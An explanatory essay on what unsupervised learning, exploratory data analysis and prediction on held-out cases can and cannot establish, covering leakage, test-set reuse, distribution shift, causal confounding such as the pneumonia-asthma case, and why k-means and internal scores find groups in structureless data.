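# Unsupervised Learning, Exploratory Data Analysis and Prediction: What Each Can and Cannot Establish

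## What separates looking for structure from predicting an outcome?

Most methods that learn from data are either supervised or unsupervised. In supervised learning, an analyst has a table of past cases with recorded outcomes and fits a rule that predicts the outcome from the other columns. In unsupervised learning, the table has no outcome column, or the analyst ignores it, and the method returns a description of the data, such as groups of similar cases or a few numbers that summarize many. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, first published in 2001), a standard textbook, makes the same distinction. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collects many examples of unsupervised methods in use, including finding common patterns of gene activity in biology and studying the distribution of galaxies in astronomy.

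In exploratory data analysis, an analyst examines data, largely with plots and simple summaries, to come up with questions and hypotheses. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the analyst fixed before examining the test data. Analysts often use unsupervised methods to explore data, but they can also explore it with hand-drawn plots.

### One table, several requests

Here are eight invented patients, with their measurements at a first clinic visit and a note of whether a complication followed within five years.

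| Patient | Age | Weight (kg) | Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 62 | 88 | no |
| B | 41 | 95 | 97 | no |
| C | 47 | 70 | 104 | no |
| D | 52 | 101 | 151 | yes |
| E | 58 | 66 | 139 | yes |
| F | 63 | 98 | 118 | no |
| G | 66 | 72 | 146 | yes |
| H | 71 | 104 | 7.9 | yes |

Suppose a doctor wants to predict the complication. The last column then holds the labels, where a label is the recorded correct answer for one case. She fits a rule to patients A to F and sets G and H aside beforehand as held-out data, which she uses only to measure performance. Her rule is a cut-off on blood sugar. Among A to F, everyone with a complication has a reading of at least 139 and everyone without one has a reading of at most 118, so she puts the cut-off halfway between, at 128.5.

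To score the rule, she needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On A to F the total is 0, because she chose the cut-off to make it 0. On the held-out patients the total is 1 out of 2, because the rule correctly predicts "yes" for G but predicts "no" for H, who did have the complication. If the rule produced probabilities, she could use squared loss, (y − ŷ)², where y is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise and ŷ is the forecast. A forecast of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.04 if the complication occurred and 0.64 if it didn't. Two held-out patients are far too few to judge the rule, since coin flips would get both right a quarter of the time. With many held-out patients from the same population, she would have a reliable estimate of the rule's error on new cases.

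Next she plots blood sugar against age, with no particular question in mind. Seven points lie between 88 and 151 mg/dL, but patient H's is almost on the axis, at 7.9. A person with a blood sugar of 7.9 mg/dL would very likely be unconscious. Much of the world measures blood sugar in mmol/L, though, and 7.9 mmol/L is about 142 mg/dL, an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes. So somebody probably entered H's result in the wrong unit, and she can check this against H's lab sheet. If the unit was wrong, correcting it reduces the held-out loss to 0. From the loss alone, she could see that the rule failed on H, but not why.

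Finally, she hides the complication column and asks for groups. Clustering means dividing cases into groups whose members are similar by a chosen measure. A common method, k-means, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each patient to the nearest centre. With H's reading corrected and two centres, k-means puts A, B and C in one group and D to H in the other, which roughly separates low from high blood sugar. Patient F is in the high group but never had the complication. This doesn't make F's placement wrong, because the method wasn't meant to sort patients by complication and the table has no column of true groups to check against.

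Converting the whole blood sugar column to mmol/L changes no fact about any patient, but it makes the numbers eighteen times smaller. Differences in weight then dominate the distances between patients, and k-means groups the light patients (A, C, E, G) and the heavy ones (B, D, F, H). Both this grouping and the earlier one are the best possible by the method's own measure in the unit used. The cut-off rule makes the same predictions after the conversion, with its threshold changing from 128.5 to about 7.1. Some supervised methods do depend on units, such as those that predict from the most similar past patients, but the doctor can try both units, compare the errors on held-out patients and keep the better version.

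Dimension reduction, which replaces many measurements per case with a few derived ones, leaves her in the same position as clustering. The classical technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across cases. For these patients, with blood sugar in mg/dL again, that sum is about 0.40 × age + 0.33 × weight + 0.86 × blood sugar, and it keeps 72% of the total variance in the three columns. It may be a useful summary, but no entry in the table could show that the weight on blood sugar should have been 0.5 instead of 0.86.

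### No recorded answer to be wrong about

Unlike a prediction, a grouping has no recorded answer to check it against. The textbook's chapter on unsupervised learning compares a supervised method to a student who answers each training case and then learns from a teacher what the correct answer was, or how large the error was. The chapter describes unsupervised learning as "learning without a teacher".

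The same chapter puts the difference in terms of probability. Write X for the measurements and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

Pr(X, Y) = Pr(Y | X) · Pr(X)

Supervised learning is about Pr(Y | X), the chances of each outcome for a patient with given measurements, and usually about just one summary of it. For each x the analyst wants the prediction μ(x) that makes the expected loss smallest:

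μ(x) = argmin over θ of E[ L(Y, θ) | X = x ]

With squared loss, μ(x) is the average outcome among patients with measurements x. For a yes-or-no complication, that is the share of them who go on to have it. How common such patients are, Pr(X), is typically of no direct concern in prediction. Unsupervised learning is limited to describing the shape of Pr(X). Clustering looks for separate peaks in it, and principal components analysis looks for a flat surface that most cases lie near. Pr(X) is a much larger target than one number per patient. An analyst can estimate and draw the whole density with up to about three variables, but with many more the cases are too sparse and she must settle for crude summaries.

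Hastie and colleagues write that supervised learning has a clear measure of success, expected loss, which analysts can estimate by cross-validation, holding out each part of the data in turn. Unsupervised learning has "no such direct measure of success". They attribute the heavy proliferation of unsupervised methods to this lack, since effectiveness "is a matter of opinion and cannot be verified directly".

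The quality of a clustering is only partly a matter of opinion. A hospital that groups its patients to plan staffing can check whether staffing improves, and *Clustering: Science or Art?* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) argues that clusterings need different tests for different uses. But such a test requires an outcome, which the original data lacked. Chang and colleagues also point out that several unsupervised methods provide no way to place a new case on a description they have already fitted, so an analyst who has set patients aside may be unable to apply the result to them.

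An analyst can create labels for data that have none. The textbook describes mixing the real rows with artificial rows drawn from a distribution g₀ that she chooses, labeling the real rows 1 and the artificial rows 0, and training a supervised method to tell them apart. If real and artificial rows carry equal total weight, the ideal output at x is g(x) / (g(x) + g₀(x)), where g is the unknown density of the real data. Since she knows g₀, she can solve for g. She can also count errors on held-out rows, but these errors measure how well the method separates real patients from artificial ones. A method could do this very well even if the data contained no distinct groups of patients.

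### Tukey's case for exploration

People examined data without a fixed question long before anyone had a theory of doing so. John Tukey, a mathematician and statistician at Princeton and Bell Labs, gave the practice its name and its best-known defence. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), he argued that inference from a sample to a population was only part of data analysis, and that statisticians were spending too much effort on optimal solutions to precisely stated problems. He preferred an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question was vague, to an exact answer to the wrong one.

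Much of the 1962 paper is about values like patient H's 7.9, which Tukey called "wild shots". He cited a colleague's estimate that they make up about 10% of typical engineering data. If their standard deviation is three times that of the rest, they contribute as much variance as the other 90% (0.1 × 3² = 0.9 × 1²). Tukey rated the simple graph above any other device for spotting the unexpected.

He wrote that physical scientists were used to "praying over" their data, examining the same numbers from many angles, and that they treated what they found as indications to be tested in another experiment. He wanted every field to have this freedom, but "alongside, and not in place of, preplanned analyses".

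Friendly (2022), in *Rememberances of Things EDA*, recounts that Tukey taught the material to Princeton students from 1968, circulated photocopied volumes from 1970, and in 1977 published the book *Exploratory Data Analysis*, which opens by calling the subject "detective work". Stephen Stigler, a statistician Friendly consulted, hypothesizes that the book had hardly any influence because drafts and former students had already spread its ideas, which were hugely influential. Peter Huber, another statistician, thought the book emphasized exploration too much and neglected its interplay with modelling.

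Tukey saw exploration as a complement to testing, not a replacement for it. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980), he held that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and described exploration as an attitude rather than a set of techniques. In his 1993 lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, he said that truly confirmatory work requires the analyst to formulate a clear question before collecting the data, and that formulating it will often depend on exploring earlier data. A controlled clinical trial is usually confirmatory throughout, but he thought it often foolish not to run an exploratory analysis alongside the main one to get ideas for the next trial. In exploration, as he understood it, the analyst also accepts that some findings are due to chance, which would be unacceptable in a test.

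Andrew Gelman (2025), a statistician who likes plots as much as Tukey did, argues in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* that the split is a historical accident. In his view, people attached "confirmatory" to p-values and "exploratory" to graphs, when both are ways of checking a model. The doctor's plot fits his account rather well, because H's reading would not have stood out if the doctor had no rough model of what blood sugar looks like. His argument is a reason not to sort the two kinds of analysis by their tools. But Tukey's 1993 condition concerns whether the question came before the data or out of them, and a graph can be used in either case.

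### Three things a pattern can mean

Someone who reports a pattern may be making a claim about the sample, about the population it came from, or about categories or causes in the world. People easily shift from one claim to another because the same sentence can often express all three.

Hastie and colleagues' chapter describes a 1987 survey in which 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area filled in questionnaires for a market research firm. An unsupervised algorithm searched the answers to 14 demographic questions in the 6,876 usable questionnaires for combinations that often occur together, and returned 6,288 rules. According to one rule, people who speak English at home, own their home and have a professional or managerial job tend to have an income of at least $40,000. Of the customers who met these three conditions, 80.8% had such an income, 2.13 times the share among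 all customers in the sample.

Counting is enough to establish a claim about a sample, but the claim may still be uninformative. In one sample, 99.7% of people who lived alone and had no children spoke English at home, but so did about 97% of everyone sampled.

The income rule may be wrong about the population in two ways. The pattern may be due to chance, though this is unlikely because about 900 people fit all of it. Or the sample may differ from the population, since it included only mall customers willing to fill in a form, and the analysis dropped more than a quarter of the forms because of missing answers. A larger sample drawn the same way would address the first problem but not the second.

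The claim about the world would be, for instance, that buying a home raises a person's income. It seems at least as likely that a higher income enables a person to buy a home. The percentages would look the same in either case, however many questionnaires the firm collected.

With the eight patients, the claim about the sample is that D to H lie close together when blood sugar is in mg/dL. The claim about the population is that a few thousand new patients would fall into the same two groups. The claim about the world is that there are two kinds of patient, perhaps two diseases, with different causes. The low-and-high grouping and the light-and-heavy grouping might both reappear in a hundred thousand new patients, each in the unit that produced it, but that alone would not mean that the two groups in either grouping are different diseases.

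Accurate prediction does not establish causes either. If the cut-off at 128.5 keeps its accuracy on thousands of held-out patients, the doctor has good evidence that it is accurate for the population they came from. But her error count is not evidence about whether lowering a patient's blood sugar would prevent the complication.

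## What does accurate prediction on new cases establish?

A test on held-out patients shows very well how often the doctor's rule will be wrong on further patients from the same population. The doctor doesn't need a theory of diabetes for this, and the test would work just as well if her rule were a neural network that nobody understood.

### How close a test score comes to the truth

Once the doctor has fixed her rule, it is either right or wrong about each patient in the population. Call the share it gets wrong e, the true error rate. Nobody can observe e directly. But each randomly chosen test patient is like a toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability e, so the share of errors among n test patients, ê, tends to be close to e. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far off it is likely to be:

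Pr(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To use the bound, the doctor picks the risk δ that she will accept of landing outside the margin, sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 1,000 test patients the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043.

| Test cases | Margin at 95% confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
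| 2 | 96 |
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

Halving the margin always takes four times as many patients.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a rule that always forecasts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, the formula puts the rule's true error between 26% and 50%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows this to between 30% and 47%. The exact method helps most when errors are rare. For example, if a rule makes no errors on 1,000 cases, its true error is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

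The margin doesn't depend on how complicated the rule is, how many columns it uses or how the doctor came up with it. But the proof requires that the test patients be independent draws from the population on which she will use the rule, that she fit the rule without any information about them, and that she not keep adjusting it in response to its test score. Published studies have violated each of these conditions.

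### Test information that leaks into training

Suppose patient G's blood sugar was missing, and the doctor filled the gap with the average reading of the other patients who had the same outcome. D and E had the complication and averaged 145, so G gets 145. The cut-off of 128.5 then "predicts" G's complication correctly, but only because the doctor used the complication to produce the reading. The same would happen for every patient with a filled-in value, so the rule would look more accurate than it would be for patients whose outcomes hadn't happened yet.

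Errors of this sort are called leakage, and they are common. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed fields using machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. Their running online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. It draws on 41 papers by researchers who checked work in their own fields. A review of 71 medical papers found 27 with no separate test set. In law, 156 of 171 papers had some form of leakage or a related fault.

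In the 2024 AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan guess that the total count of affected papers is a vast underestimate, because in many fields where somebody looks systematically, most of the sampled studies have the problem. That seems right, but we can't infer a rate for science as a whole from those fields, since people may look hardest where they already suspect trouble. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, but the paper no longer provides evidence for it.

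Their own entry in the list concerns the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models forecast the outbreak of war much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Some of the reported scores were well over 90% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code of the four papers that made this comparison and found errors that readers couldn't have caught from the papers alone. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. The fourth had included variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in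 any of the four papers.

Test cases may also depend on the training data or on each other. One review in the list found that all 17 of the satellite-imaging papers it covered had test data that were not independent of the training data. Dependence among the test cases makes the effective sample smaller. If a hospital tests a rule on 1,000 scans from 100 patients, and the rule tends to be right or wrong on all of a patient's scans at once, the margin of error is closer to 13.6 points than to 4.3.

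### Using one test set many times

Trying several rules on one test set adds little to the margin of error if the analyst writes down the whole list beforehand. For k rules, the margin that covers all of them at once is √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ). With 10,000 test cases, it is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 1.4 for a single rule.

A test set stops giving reliable error estimates when later rules depend on earlier scores. Suppose a test set has 4,000 yes-or-no labels that nobody can predict, so every rule has a true error of 50%. An analyst submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, sees the score of each, keeps the roughly 500 that did better than half and submits their majority vote. Each list she kept is slightly better than chance on these particular labels, by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages into an error of about 39% on the test set. Her true error is still 50%, so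 the score is off by 11 points, whereas the margin for a rule fixed in advance would be 2.1 points with 4,000 cases.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised the attack on which this is based. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives the test-set size needed to keep scores accurate over k submissions. The size grows like log k for submissions that do not depend on feedback, and like √k for arbitrary submissions that do. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The size grows like log k again if the leaderboard reports a score only when it beats the previous best by a large enough margin.

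The evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform, where contestants repeatedly checked their progress against one set of hidden labels and the organisers then ranked them on another set used only once. Comparing the two rankings revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, choosing settings such as the learning rate either on a separate validation set or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five tasks, but the inflation was often small compared with the variation from reshuffling the data, and tuning every model this way hardly changed their ranking.

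That defence covers only comparisons between similarly tuned models, and it assumes nobody is trying to win by luck, as Allouah and Duchi did. They built "routers" that randomly assign each question to one of two language models, submitted up to 32,768 of them to snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, and combined them by majority vote. When the benchmark revealed only new records in a single overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it also revealed which routers were unbeaten across the separate tasks, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in normal development.

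Selective reporting also inflates scores, even without feedback. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. It found that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish them all, and that Meta did so just before releasing Llama 4. If ten versions all have a true error of 20% and each is tested on its own 1,000 cases, the one with the best score will on average look about 2 percentage points better than it is.

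The same problem now arises in automated systems that rewrite themselves and keep whichever change scores better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found in experiments that keeping the best of several candidates on a reused evaluation set gave real gains as large as those of a method with statistical guarantees. But the simpler method's measured scores were well above its true performance, and it adopted changes that did not help. A reused test set may still pick a good model while giving a poor estimate of how good it is.

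### When the population changes

A larger test set narrows the margin of error around a rule's error rate in the population the test cases came from. The error rate may be different in another population, and adding more test cases from the original one won't correct for that.

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure for collecting and labelling photographs as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. With 10,000 test images, chance would explain a drop of only a point or two. One possible cause was the test-set reuse just described, since researchers had tuned to the same images for years. According to Fregonara and colleagues' summary, though, a shift in the distribution of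 images explains most of the drop, and the models that did better on the old test set mostly did better on the new one too.

The new test sets were meant to reproduce the same population, yet accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points on ImageNet. A model used at a new hospital may face a much larger change in patients, equipment and record-keeping. Doctors there need the model tested on their own patients, and the original score is at best a reason to run that test.

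### Equal accuracy from different models

Even when all the conditions hold and a rule predicts well, its accuracy does not by itself establish which variables matter.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess, two economists, tried this with house prices in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017). They used the LASSO, a form of linear regression that limits the total size of the coefficients. It picks coefficients β to

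minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ c

where yᵢ is the price of home i, xᵢ its recorded characteristics, and c a limit that the analyst chooses. The limit has the effect of setting many coefficients to exactly zero, so the fitted model comes with what looks like a short list of the variables that matter. Mullainathan and Spiess cut data from the American Housing Survey into ten random parts of about 5,000 homes and fitted the LASSO to each. Accuracy, measured by the share of price variation explained, was roughly the same every time. The lists were not. More than half of the variables went unused in each run, and a variable that the model used in one part often had a coefficient of zero in another.

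It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose every home had exactly one room per 20 square metres and cost 3,000 dollars per square metre. Then three formulas give the same price for every home:

- 3,000 × area
- 60,000 × rooms
- 1,500 × area + 30,000 × rooms

The two formulas would make the same prediction for every held-out home. On real homes their predictions would differ a little, but with 5,000 homes the better predictor may depend on which homes are in the sample. An analyst who got the second formula might report that floor area is irrelevant to price.

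Mullainathan and Spiess write that a model that predicts new cases well must have found some structure. But that structure is hard to read from the coefficients. Statisticians have proved that the LASSO will select the right variables, given enough data, if only a few variables matter and the irrelevant ones are at most weakly related to the relevant ones. Rooms and floor area are too closely related to meet the second condition, as are most things an economist would record about a house. It is also hard to put error bars on the coefficients, because the same data were used to choose the variables and to estimate their coefficients. The accuracy figure does have a proper margin of error, since it comes from homes the analyst set aside.

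### Why asthma looked protective

Even a coefficient that is the same in every sample may be a bad guide to action. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. One of the rules it produced was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

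*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains where the rule came from. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, and a model that ignored it would have made worse predictions about these patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people at high risk. The asthma problem could have been fixed, but the project dropped the neural networks because nobody could tell what similar problems they contained.

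Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer model to one of the original datasets, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The model adds up one curve for each of the 46 variables, plus a few terms for pairs of variables, so a doctor can look at each curve. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they also get earlier and more aggressive care.

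Testing on more patients wouldn't have exposed the error, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. In the notation of probability, the model estimates

Pr(death | asthma)

under the care that patients actually got, while the hospital's decision depends on

Pr(death | asthma, do(send home))

where "do" marks an action that somebody takes, as opposed to a fact that somebody observes. When nearly every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records hold almost no cases from which to estimate the second quantity. A million more records of the same kind would leave the gap where it was. Getting an answer takes an experiment, or outside knowledge of the sort the doctors had.

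Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana says it is good for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under current practice, but needs repair before it guides treatment. QuantEcon's *Machine Learning in Economics* illustrates the distinction with two toy decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether rain is likely.

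Few real decisions are as simple as whether to take an umbrella. Mullainathan and Spiess discuss judges who must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law the decision rests on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so a predictive model seems suited to it. But the records include crimes only for defendants whom judges released. If judges noticed things about the jailed defendants that were not recorded, a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for jailed ones.

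### Prediction without human labels

Some unsupervised methods fit a complete probability distribution to unlabelled data, and an analyst can score that distribution on held-out cases. These methods are an important exception to Hastie and colleagues' remark that unsupervised learning lacks a direct measure of success.

Let p be the true distribution of the cases and q the model's. The usual score is the average of −log q(x) over held-out cases x, so the model does badly when it gave low probability to something that then turned up. With enough cases the average approaches

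E[−log q(X)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the cases are and is the same for every model. KL(p‖q) is never negative, and is zero only if q matches p. A lower score therefore means that q is closer to p in KL divergence. Since nobody knows H(p), one score alone doesn't show how much a model could still improve.

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. The model gives a probability to every possible word, and training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the data, so no person has to write them. Suppose a passage reads "the patient complained of chest" and the next word is "pain". A model that gave "pain" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits (−log₂ 0.8), and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. Multiplying the probabilities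 of successive words gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that predicts next words is also a model of the distribution of texts.

The earlier guarantee still holds with some adjustment, because Hoeffding's bound requires a loss with a fixed range and −log q has no upper limit. If the model never gives any word a probability below one in a million, the loss can't exceed about 20 bits, and the margin from the table becomes about 20 times larger. With 10,000 independent documents, it is about 0.27 bits per word. The sample size is the number of documents, because words in the same document depend on each other. The earlier conditions also still apply. The model may predict a test document from memory if a copy was in the training data, and a good score on news articles doesn't show how well the model predicts medical notes.

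The score on new cases tests how well a model describes the distribution of the data. Suppose an analyst models blood sugar across a large population, once with a single bell curve and once with a mixture of two, and the mixture scores better on held-out patients. She has good evidence that the mixture describes the spread of readings more accurately. The score doesn't establish that one curve represents healthy patients and the other diabetic patients. Two bell curves would also fit a single population with a long tail of high readings better than one would, and the score would be the same whatever she called them.

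A language model's low loss on new text shows that its probabilities for the next word are good, but it does not show whether an interpretation of the model's internal parts is correct. Researchers propose meanings for patterns of activity inside the model, sometimes with the help of sparse autoencoders, unsupervised networks that express the activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If someone wrongly claimed that one of these directions stands for "fever", the model's loss on new text would be the same.

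## Why does a clustering method find groups in data that have none?

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for. If a doctor asks for two groups among patients who differ only in degree, she gets two, and the output looks the same as it would if the patients had two different diseases.

In symbols, k-means chooses its centres, c₁ to c_k, to minimise the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

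Here xᵢ is one case, and the minimum picks out the centre nearest to it. Finding the best centres exactly is too slow for most data, so the standard algorithm starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Choose k starting centres, for instance k of the cases at random.
2. Assign each case to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the cases assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case changes group.

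Steps 2 and 3 never raise the SSE, and there are a finite number of ways to divide the cases, so the algorithm always stops. It can stop at a division that isn't the best one, so analysts run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE. No step checks whether there is any gap between the groups. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, remarks that always getting exactly k clusters falsely suggests success to users.

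Hierarchical clustering, the other classical approach, doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Each case starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. Average linkage, a common way to define closeness, uses the mean distance between the members of one group and the members of the other. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at the level that gives the number of groups she wants. A thousand cases produce 999 merges and a complete tree whatever the data look like. Some newer methods, such as HDBSCAN*, can leave scattered cases out of every group as noise, but k-means can't.

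### Patients spread evenly along a line

Suppose 1,000 patients have one measurement each, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no gaps or peaks. A doctor runs k-means with k = 2, and the starting centres happen to be 0.1 and 0.2.

The boundary between the groups is halfway between the centres, at 0.15. Patients below it average 0.075 and patients above it average 0.575, so the centres move there and the boundary moves to 0.325. Over the next three rounds it moves to 0.41, 0.46 and 0.48, halving its distance to 0.5 each time. The centres end up at 0.25 and 0.75.

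Values spread evenly over a stretch of length b have a variance of b²/12. Before the split the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Each half has length 1/2, so the variance within each group is 1/48, or about 0.021. The two groups have "explained" 75% of the variance. With k equal parts the variance within groups is 1/(12k²), so the share explained is

1 − 1/k²

Ten groups explain 99%. An analyst who reported that figure without the calculation would seem to have discovered something.

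Held-out patients would not expose the problem. Their average squared distance to the nearest centre would also be about 1/48, because the two centres summarise this population that well. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, von Luxburg and Ben-David treat k-means as an exception among clustering methods because its loss is an average over single cases, so it can be estimated from a sample. The distance between a computed clustering and the true one cannot be estimated this way. They also point out that after a poor result, the algorithm may have done badly or there may have been no groups to find.

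Whether the split at 0.5 is a mistake depends on what the doctor wants it for. *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle* (Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers, 2023) distinguishes finding groups, whose members should share something beyond their recorded values, from constructing groups for a practical purpose. A hospital with two equally large clinics could sensibly send everyone below 0.5 to one and everyone else to the other, but the split wouldn't show that there are two kinds of patient.

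### Scores that need no labels

Analysts often judge a clustering by an internal score, a measure of quality computed only from the data that they clustered. Most internal scores compare how close together the members of a group are with how far apart the groups are. The best known is the silhouette, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For each case, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

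s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The value lies between −1 and 1 and is near 1 when a case is much closer to its own group than to any other. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all cases.

On the evenly spread line, a patient at 0.25 has a = 0.125 and b = 0.5, so s = 0.75. A patient at 0.45 has a = 0.205 and b = 0.30, so s is only 0.32, and a patient right at the boundary has s = 0. For any patient at x below 0.5,

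s(x) = (0.5 − 2x²) / (0.75 − x)

Averaging this from 0 to 0.5 gives 2 − 1.25 ln 3, or about 0.63. The upper half is a mirror image, so the whole clustering has the same score.

By the usual rule of thumb, from Kaufman and Rousseeuw's 1990 textbook *Finding Groups in Data*, an average silhouette between 0.51 and 0.70 means that the analyst has found a reasonable structure. Researchers do read the score this way. *Interpolation based consensus clustering for gene expression time series*, for example, states that a high silhouette indicates a good clustering result. The score here is 0.63, which is within the "reasonable" range, even though the method has only cut a featureless line in half.

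Two other popular scores do no better. The variance ratio criterion, also called the Calinski–Harabasz index, divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, with an adjustment for the number of groups:

VRC = [(SSE₁ − SSE_k) / (k − 1)] / [SSE_k / (n − k)]

On the line SSE₁ is k² times SSE_k, so the formula reduces to (k + 1)(n − k). The Davies–Bouldin index adds up the average distances to the centre in two neighbouring groups and divides by the distance between their centres, so a low value is good. On the line it is 0.5 for every k. With 1,000 patients the scores are:

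| Groups | Variance explained | Silhouette (high is good) | Variance ratio (high is good) | Davies–Bouldin (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 | 2,994 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.59 | 3,988 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.57 | 4,980 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.54 | 10,890 | 0.50 |

The silhouette is highest for two groups, but it stays above 0.51 however many groups the doctor asks for, so any number would pass the rule of thumb. The variance ratio keeps improving as groups are added, far beyond any number an analyst would try. The Davies–Bouldin index gives no reason to prefer one number to another.

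The table has no row for one group because these scores are undefined for a single group. The silhouette uses distances to another group, and the variance ratio would divide by zero. An analyst can use the scores to rank groupings but not to show that the right number of groups is one.

Schubert ran many such criteria on points spread evenly in two dimensions. The silhouette was highest at 4 groups. The variance ratio was highest at 9 groups when he tried up to 10, and at 20 when he tried up to 25. He notes that the variance ratio resembles the F-statistic, which is used to test whether groups have different averages. The usual test is invalid here because k-means has already chosen the groups to make their averages differ. One criterion, a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, did identify the points as a single group. It penalises every extra centre and does have a value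 at k = 1.

Many analysts skip the scores and use an elbow plot, which shows the SSE against k. They look for the point where the curve bends and flattens, because they expect the error to fall a lot when real groups are separated and only a little when a real group is split in two. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the belief that the bend marks the right number of groups "statistical folklore". On the line, the average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.021, 0.009 and 0.005 as k goes from 1 to 4, and most people would see a bend at two or three. Schubert drew the plot for three well-separated groups, for evenly spread points and for a single bell-shaped cloud, and the curves looked much alike. Where the bend appears also depends on how the axes are scaled and how many values of k are plotted.

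### Each score has a favourite shape

Internal scores can also fail when the data have real groups. Suppose two parallel rows of trees are each 10 metres long and 2 metres apart. Anyone looking at them would see two groups. The variance is 1 between the rows and 8.33 within a row, so grouping the trees by row explains 11% of the variance. Splitting both rows across the middle explains 67%. K-means with k = 2 produces the split across the middle, and the variance ratio is about 17 times as high for that split as for the grouping by row.

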